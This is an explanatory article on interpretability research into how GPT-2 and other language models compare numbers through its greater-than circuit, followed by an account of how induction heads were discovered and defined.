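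Suppose a model given the 1732 prompt assigns a probability of 0.02 to "31", 0.03 to "32", 0.15 to "33" and 0.70 to "45", with the remaining 0.10 on tokens that are not years. The probability difference is (0.15 + 0.70) − (0.02 + 0.03) = 0.80, and the cutoff sharpness is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The table compares this invented model with some cruder ones on the same prompt.

| Invented model, start year 1732 | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
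|---|---|---|
| The distribution above | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Always answers 99 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always answers the next year, 33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeats the start year, 32 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gives all 100 two-digit answers equal probability | 0.34 | 0.00 |

A model that always answers 99 gets a perfect probability difference for every start year in the dataset without using the start year. Its cutoff sharpness is zero except when YY is 98, and averages about 0.01 over the 97 values of YY. A high probability difference alone therefore does not show that a model compares anything with YY.

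Cutoff sharpness has the opposite weakness. A model could satisfy "greater than" with a gradual rise after YY and score low, while a model that only added one to YY would get a perfect score. Hanna and colleagues acknowledged that this measure is not necessarily connected to the greater-than operation. They included it because GPT-2's answers had a strikingly sharp cutoff, and they wanted to check whether it remained when they disabled parts of the model.

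On average, GPT-2 small assigned valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid years, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so invalid years received at most about 9% on average.

The mean cutoff sharpness was 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. The mean is lower than the 13% in the invented example, but GPT-2 spreads its answers over many years. If it divided 90% of its probability evenly among the 15 years after YY, each would get 6%. The large standard deviation suggests that the step varied greatly in size between prompts.

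Two further checks, which Hanna and colleagues put in an appendix, gave similar results:

- The model's most probable answer was valid on every prompt, and 98.6% of its five most probable answers were valid. This is about as high as the second figure can go, because a start year of 1798 leaves only one valid answer.
- When the prompt stopped before the final "17", the model had to supply the century too. The researchers examined its 100 most probable tokens, which held 95% of the probability, and found that 94% of that share (89% of the total) was on valid continuations. This is a looser test, since "17" alone counts as valid after 1732 whatever digits might follow.

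GPT-2's top answer was always a valid year, but the top answer alone would have been a poor measure for experiments on the model's internals. An intervention could move a lot of probability to invalid years and still leave a valid year on top. The probability difference reflects even small shifts of this kind.

Both measures assume that the last two digits form one token. The dataset's Hugging Face page gives Hanna's adaptation for models that split years differently. Llama 3, for instance, splits 1742 into "174" and "2", so it may need two predictions to determine whether an end year is valid. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to first tokens above 174, 0.3 to 174 itself and 0.1 to lower ones, and that after "174" it assigns 0.8 to digits above 2 and 0.2 to the rest. The valid years then have a total probability of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.84, the invalid ones have 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16,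 and the probability difference is 0.68.

### What had to be inside the model

The moving edge implies that attention heads bring information about YY to the last token, and Dahiya and Blondin's experiments on fully trained Pythia models support this. When they replaced the vector at the YY token with one from a prompt with a different start year, the probability difference fell by between 0.67 and 0.74, so nearly all of the models' success on the task depended on that vector.

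The model has to do more than bring YY to the end of the prompt. In the IOI task, the right name is already in the prompt, so a head can produce the answer by copying it. In a year prompt, the only two-digit ending available to copy is YY, which is a wrong answer. Some part of the model therefore has to use YY to raise the scores of the numbers above it.

The answers don't show which part does this. An MLP could, but so could an attention head, because the linear step that a head applies to the information it moves could turn "32" into a preference for 33 and above. (Patching later pointed mainly to the MLPs in the last few layers.)

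The answers also don't show what kind of procedure produces the edge. GPT-2 could have a lookup table that stores which endings come later than each start year, or it could make a general comparison by representing numbers along a scale and checking which is further along. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes something like this general comparison in Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Given a list of numbers, Qwen adds up linear representations of the numbers so far and computes a flag for whether the latest is the largest.

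Either procedure could produce the same grid. A lookup table covering 97 start years and 100 possible answers would need only 9,700 entries, far fewer than GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters. The training text probably also contains many of the year ranges the table would need.

*Integer tokenization is insane* makes a stronger claim, that GPT-2 must rely on memory for calculations with small numbers because each has its own token. This claim is too strong for comparing numbers. GPT-2 receives "32" and "33" as single tokens, without their separate digits, so it does have to learn where each number falls in the order. Once it has, it could use a single procedure to compare any two of them.

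GPT-2 could also produce these answers without a separate comparison, by adding a plausible duration to the start year. Durations are positive, so the answers would always come after YY, and long durations are rare, so the probabilities would fall after 15 or 20 years. This one process would explain both edges of the high-probability region, whereas the name "greater-than" describes only the lower one.

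Finding the circuit did not settle whether GPT-2 compares the years or recalls memorised answers. Hanna and colleagues wrote on their poster for the study that GPT-2 may have memorised the greater-than response. Goodfire later found some features in a simplified copy of the model that were active before larger numbers in many kinds of text, including prices and percentages. Another feature affected the answer only when the start year ended in 11, which looks more like memorisation. Goodfire selected all of these features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711, so the number of each kind is little evidence of which procedure is more important.

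### Why the contrast prompts use 01

To find the parts of the model that depend on YY, Hanna and colleagues needed contrast prompts with a different start year. Changing 1732 to 1757 would have been a poor choice, because a component that received 57 instead of 32 would favour years after 57, which are also valid answers to the original prompt. The patch could therefore change what the component did without lowering the probability difference.

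The replacement year has to be earlier than the original, and 01 is the earliest ending that works throughout the dataset, because 00 would turn the year into a single token and positions in the two prompts would no longer match. In the 1701 prompt, every answer from 02 to 99 is valid. If a component normally favours years after 32, giving it this input should make it favour years after 01. That includes the 31 answers from 02 to 32, which are wrong for the original prompt, so the probability difference should fall.

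GPT-2 gives less probability to years more than 15 or 20 years after the start year, which should make the test more sensitive. If the whole model received 01 instead of 32 and spread its probability evenly over the 98 years after 01, 67 of those years would still be valid for a start year of 1732, and the probability difference would still be 0.37. If it favours the first 15 or 20 years after 01 instead, most of its probability will be on years that are too early.

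*Beyond Patching* (2026), which proposes a new method for finding circuits, still uses these prompts. It uses the change to 01 as the baseline for the greater-than circuit and describes that change as removing the lower-bound constraint.

When the start year ends in 02, changing it to 01 makes only one more answer valid, so the test is weak for the earliest years. Both the original and the contrast prompt require a year later than the start year, so patching would miss a component that detected the phrase "lasted from the year" and signalled that the answer should be later, whatever the start year.

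The year 01 is also unusual for GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues examined one of the heads that bring the start year, YY, to the end of the sentence, and found that it attended rather little to YY when YY was 01. A patch from a 01 prompt can therefore both supply the wrong year and weaken the signal about the year, and the resulting fall in the probability difference does not show how much each effect contributed.

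## How GPT-2 computes greater-than, and when it does so wrongly

Hanna and colleagues used the 01 prompts to trace the greater-than computation back from the logits. They first patched each component's direct route to the logits at the last token. Head 9.1 and MLPs 8 to 11, the last four MLPs in the model, mattered most. The researchers then patched the routes into each of these MLPs, starting with MLP 11.

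On the 1732 prompt, the circuit they found works like this:

1. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last token to "32" and add information about it to the running sum.
2. MLP 8 transforms this information, mainly for the benefit of the MLPs after it.
3. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 raise the scores of years after 32.

### Carrying the start year

To see what the heads write, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a component's output into token scores as if it were the model's final vector. The heads' outputs raised the start year's own ending more than any other token. This confirms the prediction from behaviour that attention heads bring YY to the last token. More surprisingly, they bring it in a form that promotes "32" as the next token, even though "32" is a wrong answer.

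Two of the seven heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also the induction heads of the IOI circuit. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) class two more, 5.1 and 7.10, as induction heads. At the final "17", an induction head should find the earlier "17" and promote the token that followed it, "32". That would explain where these heads attend and what they write. Tigges and colleagues also list induction heads among the components that support greater-than.

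If this is right, the circuit finds YY partly because the century occurs twice. Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit only on prompts that repeat the digits before YY, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuit would work without the repetition.

What the heads read at the YY position comes mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. Feeding activity from the 01 prompts into the heads' values destroyed the circuit's performance, whereas doing the same to their queries and keys reduced it by only 15%. This makes sense, since the heads should attend to the same position in every prompt and only the number there changes.

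### Turning it into a preference for later years

The logit lens shows a clear greater-than pattern in MLPs 9 and 10, which raise the logits of years after YY. MLP 8 has no such pattern. To check whether MLP 8 contributes through the later MLPs instead, Hanna and colleagues patched its direct route to the logits and its indirect routes separately. They did the same for MLPs 9 and 10.

| Component | Fall in performance with direct route patched | Fall with indirect routes patched |
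|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 therefore works mainly through other MLPs, MLP 10 works mainly on the logits directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. MLP 11 can only affect the logits directly. These figures are not shares of a total, since the direct effects of the three MLPs in the table already add up to 98% without MLP 11.

Circuit analysis showed that several MLPs work on the comparison in steps and that MLP 11 boosts roughly the first 50 years after YY, neither of which was evident from the model's answers. Hanna and colleagues interpret the 50-year window as a maximum duration for the event. The window may contribute to the decline in the model's probabilities for distant years, but it doesn't explain why the decline starts after only 15 to 20 years.

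### Testing the whole circuit

Hanna and colleagues then ran the original prompt through the circuit's connections and the 01 prompt through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%. This is a demanding test, because every head outside the circuit still sends the circuit's MLPs activity from the 01 prompt. The cutoff at the start year was slightly sharper than in the full model, at 8% compared with 6%.

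In the opposite test, the circuit received the 01 prompt and the rest of the model received the original. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning that the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones, as expected if it treated the war as having begun in 1701. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, and the rest of the model can't do the task without it.

They also tried other circuits of similar size in the same layers. Circuits with no intact path from the input through the heads and MLPs to the logits performed very poorly. Among circuits with at least one such path, performance rose with each component shared with the original circuit, and shared MLPs made the most difference. They then added the early components that prepare YY and replaced most of the heads' previous inputs with 01 activity. The probability difference was almost unchanged at 71.5%.

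*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) searched for the greater-than circuit again, counting the same connection at different token positions as separate connections. The circuits it found matched the model about as well as those from a search that ignored position, but had far fewer connections. This fits the account above, in which the start year enters at one position and the comparison happens at another.

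The original and 01 prompts both call for a later year, so the circuit explains only how the model processes YY once it has begun to treat the text as a greater-than task.

### Why no single neuron can compare

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which becomes more or less active depending on the input and writes a fixed vector in proportion to its activity. MLP 10 has 3,072 of them. Leaving aside the final rescaling, their combined direct effect on the score of an end year $y$ is

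$$\text{effect}(y, YY) = \sum_{n=1}^{3072} a_n(YY)\,w_n(y)$$

where $a_n(YY)$ is the activity of neuron $n$ for that start year and $w_n(y)$ is its fixed effect on $y$. The start year changes only the first factor. A neuron can therefore turn its pattern up or down but cannot move it along the line of years.

Suppose a neuron raises the scores of all end years from 33 to 99. This is ideal for a war that began in 1732. For a war that began in 1757, the neuron would still raise the scores of 33 to 57 along with those of the valid years, however strongly it activated. Greater-than needs a cutoff that changes with the start year, so a single neuron with a fixed pattern can't compute it alone.

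A group of neurons can produce a moving edge. For example, neuron A might raise the scores of years above 30, B those above 50 and C those above 70. If A is active for start years in the 30s and 40s, B for those in the 50s and 60s, and C for later ones, the edge moves in three coarse steps. More neurons make the steps finer. A rough version needs far fewer than 97 neurons, but a model would need at least 97 to produce a perfectly flat step at each of the 97 start years in the dataset, because no combination of the patterns for 96 start years gives the pattern for the remaining one.

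Hanna and colleagues found something similar but less tidy in MLP 10. Most neurons had almost no effect when patched one at a time. Of the ten most important, one raised the logits of later years whatever the start year. Another contributed nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but had a distinct pattern for the rest. A third lowered the logits of all years when the start year was in roughly the last decade of the century, where few answers are valid. Together the ten produced an imperfect greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a sharper one. Because the logit lens ignores the rescaling before the logits, the researchers repeated the analysis with path patching and got the same patterns with different magnitudes.

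*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes MLP 10 more simply. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for an MLP, built from features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Several features in the substitute for MLP 10 were active for start years in a certain range and raised the model's scores for the years after it, much like neurons A, B and C. The start year reached these features through head 9.1, as in the original circuit.

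A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, whereas it took many more neurons to do the same. But the substitute never matched the real MLP, and adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance. Some of the simplicity may therefore come from the approximation.

### An order the model may not need

The MLPs may compare years by using the order of the years in their inputs. Hanna and colleagues took one prompt for each of the 97 start years and reduced the vectors entering MLP 8 to two dimensions. The points lay clockwise in order of start year. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, had the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not. Most of the order was already in GPT-2's initial encodings of the numbers, although 02 to 09 formed a separate cluster.

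To test whether GPT-2 compares years by their place in this order, the researchers removed the dimensions in which they had seen it, and performance hardly changed. They then used a stronger method, LEACE, to erase all the information about YY that a linear readout could extract from the heads' outputs. The probability difference fell by 17 percentage points, to 64.7%, whereas corrupting the whole circuit had lowered it by 118 points.

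The visible order is real, but GPT-2 keeps most of its ability when that order is erased. There are at least two possible explanations. Information about YY may remain in a form that a nonlinear MLP can use but no linear readout can extract, or it may reach the MLPs by a route that the erasure did not affect. The experiment shows that GPT-2 can do without the linear information, but not that it normally does.

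Other language models also represent numbers in order. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different model families encode numbers with nearly the same combination of waves, and that their encodings are largely interchangeable. This doesn't establish which part of the encoding a model uses to compare numbers.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 8B on comparing pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. The model got 6% wrong when only the units differed, 3% when only the tens did and 8% when only the hundreds did. If it placed both numbers on one smooth scale and did nothing else, numbers 100 apart should be far easier to compare than numbers 1 apart. The errors are consistent with the model also representing each digit separately.

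### Where the circuit carries over and where it shouldn't

Hanna and colleagues next reworded the prompts and ran the original circuit on them, giving everything outside the circuit 01 activity. The nouns and most of the years in the table are illustrative, and "recovered" means the share of the full model's performance that the circuit kept.

| Prompt | Suitable answer | GPT-2's answer | Components used |
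|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | Original circuit, 98.8% recovered |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | Original circuit, 88.9% recovered |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | Above 32 | Above 32 | Original circuit, 67.8% recovered; 90.3% with additions |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Original circuit, over 90% recovered |
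| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | Below 32 | Above 32 | Original circuit, over 90% recovered |
| "1732 is smaller than 17" | Above 32 | 32 | A different set |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16" | Below 32 | Spread evenly around 32 | A different set |
| "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" | 05 | Often 04 | A different set |

The price prompts show that the circuit isn't limited to dates. The rising sequence needed the whole original circuit plus MLP 7 and two more attention heads.

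The reversed and BC prompts are the most informative failures. A war that ended in 1732 must have started earlier, but GPT-2 favours later years, using the same circuit that gives right answers elsewhere. Replacing the activity of the circuit's components with activity from prompts whose year ends in 01 improved the answers, because it shifted the model towards years soon after 01, most of which are correct for these prompts.

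The circuit also operates when the text gives no reason to prefer a larger number. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 random lists of years from one century. After a short list, it mostly predicted numbers above the last one. As the lists grew, smaller numbers became steadily more likely, reaching half of the predictions at 20 items. Greater-than seems to be something like a default for pairs of years that weakens gradually as evidence against it builds up. It would suit ordinary text, where the later year usually comes second.

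### Same answers, different machinery

For the prompts in the table with "lasted from", "started" and "ended … and started", GPT-2 produces years above 32 through the same circuit. It does so for the rising sequence too, but through a larger, partly different circuit. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell these cases apart.

GPT-2 must first detect from the context that a comparison is needed, then carry out the comparison with YY. Prompts can use the same comparison circuit but activate it in different ways. The reversed prompt fails because GPT-2 applies greater-than where it should apply less-than. On the "smaller than" prompt, GPT-2 answers YY, and the comparison circuit is not responsible for that answer. Fixing these two errors would require changes to different parts of the model.

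Rai and colleagues found that partial sharing of circuits between task variants is common. They compared 136 pairs of variants across IOI and three other tasks. In 86 pairs, one variant's circuit worked on the other variant but not the reverse. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. One explanation for one-way transfer is that one mechanism contains the other, as the rising-sequence circuit seems to contain the year-span circuit. If so, the rising-sequence circuit should do well on the original year prompts, even though the year-span circuit falls short on sequences.

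### Memorised answers or general arithmetic

The circuit's MLPs could be comparing the years or looking up stored answers. Hanna and colleagues placed GPT-2 somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic. The model shows some generality, since it can often recognise a greater-than context and find the relevant number, even when that number is a price. But it fails at related operations such as less-than, and the researchers could not show that its ordered number representations matter.

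GPT-2's failures on the changed prompts are weak evidence about how its comparing machinery works inside. If the model used that machinery in the wrong context, it would fail on reversed prompts whether the machinery was a lookup table or a perfect general procedure for comparing numbers. The failures mostly concern when GPT-2 uses the machinery, though they do show that it lacks a general grasp of comparison that it can apply in either direction.

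The neurons are more relevant, and they suggest that a table and a rule may not be the only possibilities. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four larger models add, subtract, multiply and divide. A few attention heads carry the numbers to the last position, and the middle and late MLPs then produce the answer, much as in GPT-2's greater-than circuit. About 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the performance. Many of them responded to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and made the answers that fit it more likely.

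Many neurons together produce the answer to "226 − 68 =". Each slightly raises the scores of a set of answers that includes 158, and the model outputs 158 because it belongs to many of those sets. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and a program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. This method is more general than storing every sum separately, but it is not a procedure like column addition.

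GPT-2's MLP 10 seems to work the same way. Its neurons and transcoder features cover overlapping ranges of start years, and the cutoff between earlier and later years appears only when their effects are added together. This is an analogy, because the study of arithmetic did not include comparison, but it fits what is known of the circuit better than a pure lookup table or a single rule. It also fits the mix of specific and general features that Goodfire found.

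### Number comparison in later models

The evidence that linear number representations matter is stronger in larger models. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether one footballer was born before another. They found a direction in each model's activity that tracked birth year. Pushing the representation of the second person along this direction flipped the answer much more often than pushing it in a random direction. The advantage was small for comparisons of latitude, but the model they tested on those was barely better than chance even without the push.

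*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* traces how a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters compares two numbers when the prompt asks for their maximum. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, along a separate direction, so the summed vector at that position represents both numbers. Neurons in the same layer's MLP then compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in the next layer combine these results into a signal for which number is larger across the whole range. Freezing 12 of these neurons greatly reduced the effect of changing the number representations.

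Qwen's signal marks the position of the larger number, not its value. Inserting activity from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer 3. The inserted activity indicated that the first number was larger, so the model gave the first number in its own prompt.

Qwen's local comparisons resemble the ranges in GPT-2's MLP 10, but the final signal differs. Qwen has to choose between two numbers, so a single yes-or-no value is enough, while GPT-2 has to raise the logits of a whole set of years, and its neurons can add to those logits directly.

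The Qwen and GPT-2 experiments tested different things, so together they don't show that Qwen uses linear number representations and GPT-2 does not. When researchers changed the representation in Qwen, the answer changed with it, which shows that the representation is sufficient to control the answer. GPT-2 kept most of its performance after researchers erased the representation, so the representation isn't necessary there. Both could be true of the same model, and the Qwen study explicitly makes no claim of necessity. Its number pairs also had different leading digits and were at least 10 apart, so it provides little evidence about close comparisons.

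A larger model can encode which of two numbers is greater and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. For seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity picked the larger number more than 93% of the time. The models' own answers were right only 50–70% of the time, and two models almost always named the second number. The seven models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, scored 94% on the mixed-notation questions.

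The classifier shows that the information was available, but not that the model used it. The same limitation applied to Hanna and colleagues' finding of ordered years in GPT-2. Yuchi and colleagues found some evidence of a link between the information and the models' performance by training the models on the task while also rewarding activity from which the classifier could read the answer. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, compared with 91.6% after ordinary training on the task.

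Units complicate the comparison further, since 5 miles is more than 50 metres. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that models make such comparisons using separate rules of thumb for the numbers and the units. It tested prompts for the smaller quantity as well as the larger and varied the word order, the kinds of change that exposed errors in GPT-2's circuit.

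The greater-than mechanism also survives in DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that DistilGPT-2 gave valid years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2, but its accuracy on IOI was only 35.2%, compared with 94.8%. Its head 4.1 behaved much like GPT-2's head 9.1, with a correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns, and its last two MLPs did the late processing.

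They describe this as the student moving the mechanism into its shallower layers. A simpler possibility is that DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 started as a copy of GPT-2's head 9.1 and kept the same function, since DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. Either way, greater-than seems to need fewer successive steps than IOI, in which one set of heads must mark the repeated name before another can copy the correct name.

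## Repeated text and the discovery of induction heads

Researchers found induction heads before the IOI and greater-than studies appeared. They were studying much smaller models to work out what a two-layer model can do that a one-layer model cannot. Behavioural studies had already shown that language models reuse earlier text, but not how they do it.

### What behaviour had shown

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word and keeps a fixed-size summary of it. They altered the earlier text and measured how much worse the network predicted the next word. The network used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The network seemed to retain roughly what the distant text was about, but not its word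 order.

They also tested whether the LSTM copied words. When a word had already occurred in the last 50 tokens, deleting its earlier occurrences raised the LSTM's perplexity on it (the exponential of the average loss) by almost 9%, while deleting everything more than 50 tokens back raised it by about 3.5%. When a word had occurred only in the distant text, deleting those occurrences raised perplexity by 2%, and deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. So the LSTM copied words from nearby text but used the general topic to predict words that had occurred only further back.

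Engineers had already built an add-on, the neural cache, to make up for this weakness. It stores each earlier word with the network's state at that point. When the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it. Removing the cache raised perplexity on words found only in the distant text by 28% for news articles and 53% for Wikipedia. Transformers, the kind of network used in GPT-2, turned out to learn something similar without anyone building it in.

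*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that a transformer's loss falls along a power law as a token's position in the text increases, so later tokens are easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues later used this drop in loss as their measure of in-context learning.

The curve alone is weak evidence about mechanism, because some of the fall comes from language itself. Even for an ideal predictor, extra context can't make the next token harder to predict on average, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) hypothesises that the remaining uncertainty also falls as a power law. The trend also depends on the kind of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a similar trend across the frames of a video but not across the pixels of an image, where loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre. A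 model could produce a falling curve by recognising the topic, recalling names or continuing exact repetitions, and the average loss would not distinguish these.

### Finding the heads in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues began with models small enough to analyse through their weights, with one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, ten of the twelve heads mainly copied: attending to a token raised that token's own score. Where these heads attended depended on fixed associations learned in training. For example, the tokeniser treats "Ralph" as one token after a space but otherwise splits it into "R" and "alph". When the current token was "R", some heads attended to an earlier "Ralph" and promoted "alph". This resembles continuing a repetition, but it only works for pairs of tokens the model has learned to associate.

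Elhage and colleagues used the weights of a two-layer model to measure how strongly each second-layer head read from each first-layer head. One first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads read its output through their keys. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, those second-layer heads often attended to an earlier instance of the token that came next, as in the repeated names "Dursley" and "Potters".

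This suggested that the heads were looking up what had followed the current token earlier in the text. The researchers tested this by running the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which they called "likely the hardest test one can give them", and the heads still attended to the right places.

The researchers then returned to the weights to test this explanation. If it was right, each induction head should have one matrix that matches identical tokens and another that copies the attended token. Both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that tokens raise their own scores. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on this measure for both matrices. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong connections to the first layer, but a connection can be strong without having positive eigenvalues, so the selection did not guarantee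 the result. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have them and still lower some tokens' own scores.

The published account was slightly too simple because of a software bug. The bug distorted the measured connections between heads, and happened to highlight the ones induction heads need and hide others. The corrected measurements still showed the link to the previous-token head, but they also showed that two of the induction heads read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

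Elhage and colleagues, who credit Chris Olah with the discovery of induction heads, were interested in how models adapt to their context. They found an unexplained connection between heads and worked out what it was for, rather than starting from a rule inferred from the model's answers.

### How an induction head works

Take the sequence "lamp river seven cloud lamp". If the pattern repeats, the next token is "river".

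1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position copies information about the token before it. At "river" it stores the fact that "lamp" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "lamp" forms a query for positions that followed "lamp".
3. The key at "river" matches, so the head attends there.
4. The head copies "river" and raises its score as the next token.

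| Position | Token | Preceding token, available to the key | Match with "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | None | No |
| 2 | river | lamp | Yes |
| 3 | seven | river | No |
| 4 | cloud | seven | No |
| 5 | lamp | cloud | No |

If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect. The head copies the word "river", but that word does not affect where the head attends, so the same head can continue sequences that did not appear in training.

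The difference from a first-layer head can be written as a difference in attention scores. Leaving position aside, let $t_i$ stand for the current token, $t_j$ for an earlier one and $W$ for a matrix that gives high scores to identical tokens:

$$\text{first layer: } t_i^{\top} W\, t_j \qquad\qquad \text{induction: } t_i^{\top} W\, t_{j-1}$$

With the first formula, the final "lamp" matches the earlier "lamp". The second formula shifts the keys by one place, so the final "lamp" matches the token after the earlier "lamp" instead.

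A standard model needs two layers to do this. In both the example and "seven river lamp cloud lamp", "river" is the second token, "cloud" is the fourth and "lamp" is the last. The right continuation of the new sequence is "cloud". A first-layer head's attention depends only on the current token, each earlier token and their positions, so it is split between "river" and "cloud" in the same ratio in both sequences, regardless of which one followed "lamp". An earlier head has to move that information to "river" or "cloud".

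Olsson and colleagues checked this reasoning by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ during training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at "river" is almost the ordinary key for "lamp", so one layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change did develop the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models largely lack.

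### A second route to the same token

Olsson and colleagues also reported evidence that GPT-2 has another way to build an induction head, using positions. In the example, it would work like this:

1. At the final "lamp", an earlier head attends to the first "lamp" and copies its position, 1.
2. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, to 2.
3. The head attends to position 2, finds "river" and promotes it.

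This mechanism stores the useful information at the second "lamp" and uses it in the query, whereas the one that Elhage and colleagues described stores it at "river" and uses it in the key. The small models in both studies could not use the position route because, unlike GPT-2, they do not add positional information to the residual stream.

Both routes produce the same answer and the same attention pattern in the induction head, so telling them apart requires an experiment on the earlier heads. One option is to corrupt what the previous-token head writes at "river" and check whether the induction head still attends there. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit suggest that GPT-2 small uses the key route, at least on IOI prompts.

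### The definition and the random-token test

The 2021 study had not defined induction heads precisely. Olsson and colleagues conceded that the name had covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They also wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, where MLPs make it much harder to read a mechanism from the weights. They therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It has to show two properties:

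- **Prefix matching:** the head attends to earlier tokens that followed a previous occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The prefix-matching test uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated four times. The score is the average attention a head gives from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier repeats. The copying test measures how much the head raises the score of the attended token compared with the other tokens in a random sample. Both scores are averaged over ten sequences.

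Using random tokens rules out other explanations for a correct prediction. After "The cat sat on the", a model might predict "mat" because it has memorised the phrase, because a noun fits the grammar, or because "mat" occurred earlier. In a random sequence, grammar and memorised phrases don't help. The test also excludes heads like those in the one-layer model, which copy an earlier token because it would plausibly come next.

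The effect on the whole model's loss can be large. Suppose 25 tokens are drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 and then repeated. On the first pass, no model can have an expected average loss below 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,257. On the second pass, a model that used only the set of tokens that had occurred, not their order, could assign equal probability to each of the 25 and get a loss of 3.2. A model that also used their order could get close to zero.

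A low loss on the second pass through repeated text is behavioural evidence that the model uses the order of the earlier tokens, but it doesn't show that the model does so with induction heads. Induction heads are also defined by their behaviour, but researchers have to look inside the model to observe it, by recording each head's attention and output.

In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights, which ties the new definition to the mechanism found earlier. There was no such check for larger models, but the definition made it easy to search other models. Tom Lieberum used it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

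### Repeated lists in ordinary sentences

Armeni, Honey and Linzen published a fuller behavioural study of repetition, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, in October 2022. It came out after both papers on induction heads, but they describe it as concurrent with the work of Olsson and colleagues. They used a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. The second list had the same nouns in the same order, the same nouns shuffled, or new nouns.

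They measured surprisal, which is the loss in bits, and expressed the second list's surprisal as a percentage of the first's. The table gives the medians for lists of ten unrelated nouns. Both models have GPT-2 small's twelve-layer architecture, but the researchers trained one on a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Second list | GPT-2 | Model trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
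| Same nouns, shuffled | 58% | 92% |
| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

A noun with a surprisal of 12 bits in the first list (a probability of about 1 in 4,000) would have 2% of that in the second, or 0.24 bits (a probability of about 85%). GPT-2 recalled the list almost perfectly, and about as well with 435 tokens of story between the lists as with 26. The LSTM in the same study showed only a faint memory of the nouns' general category and none of their order.

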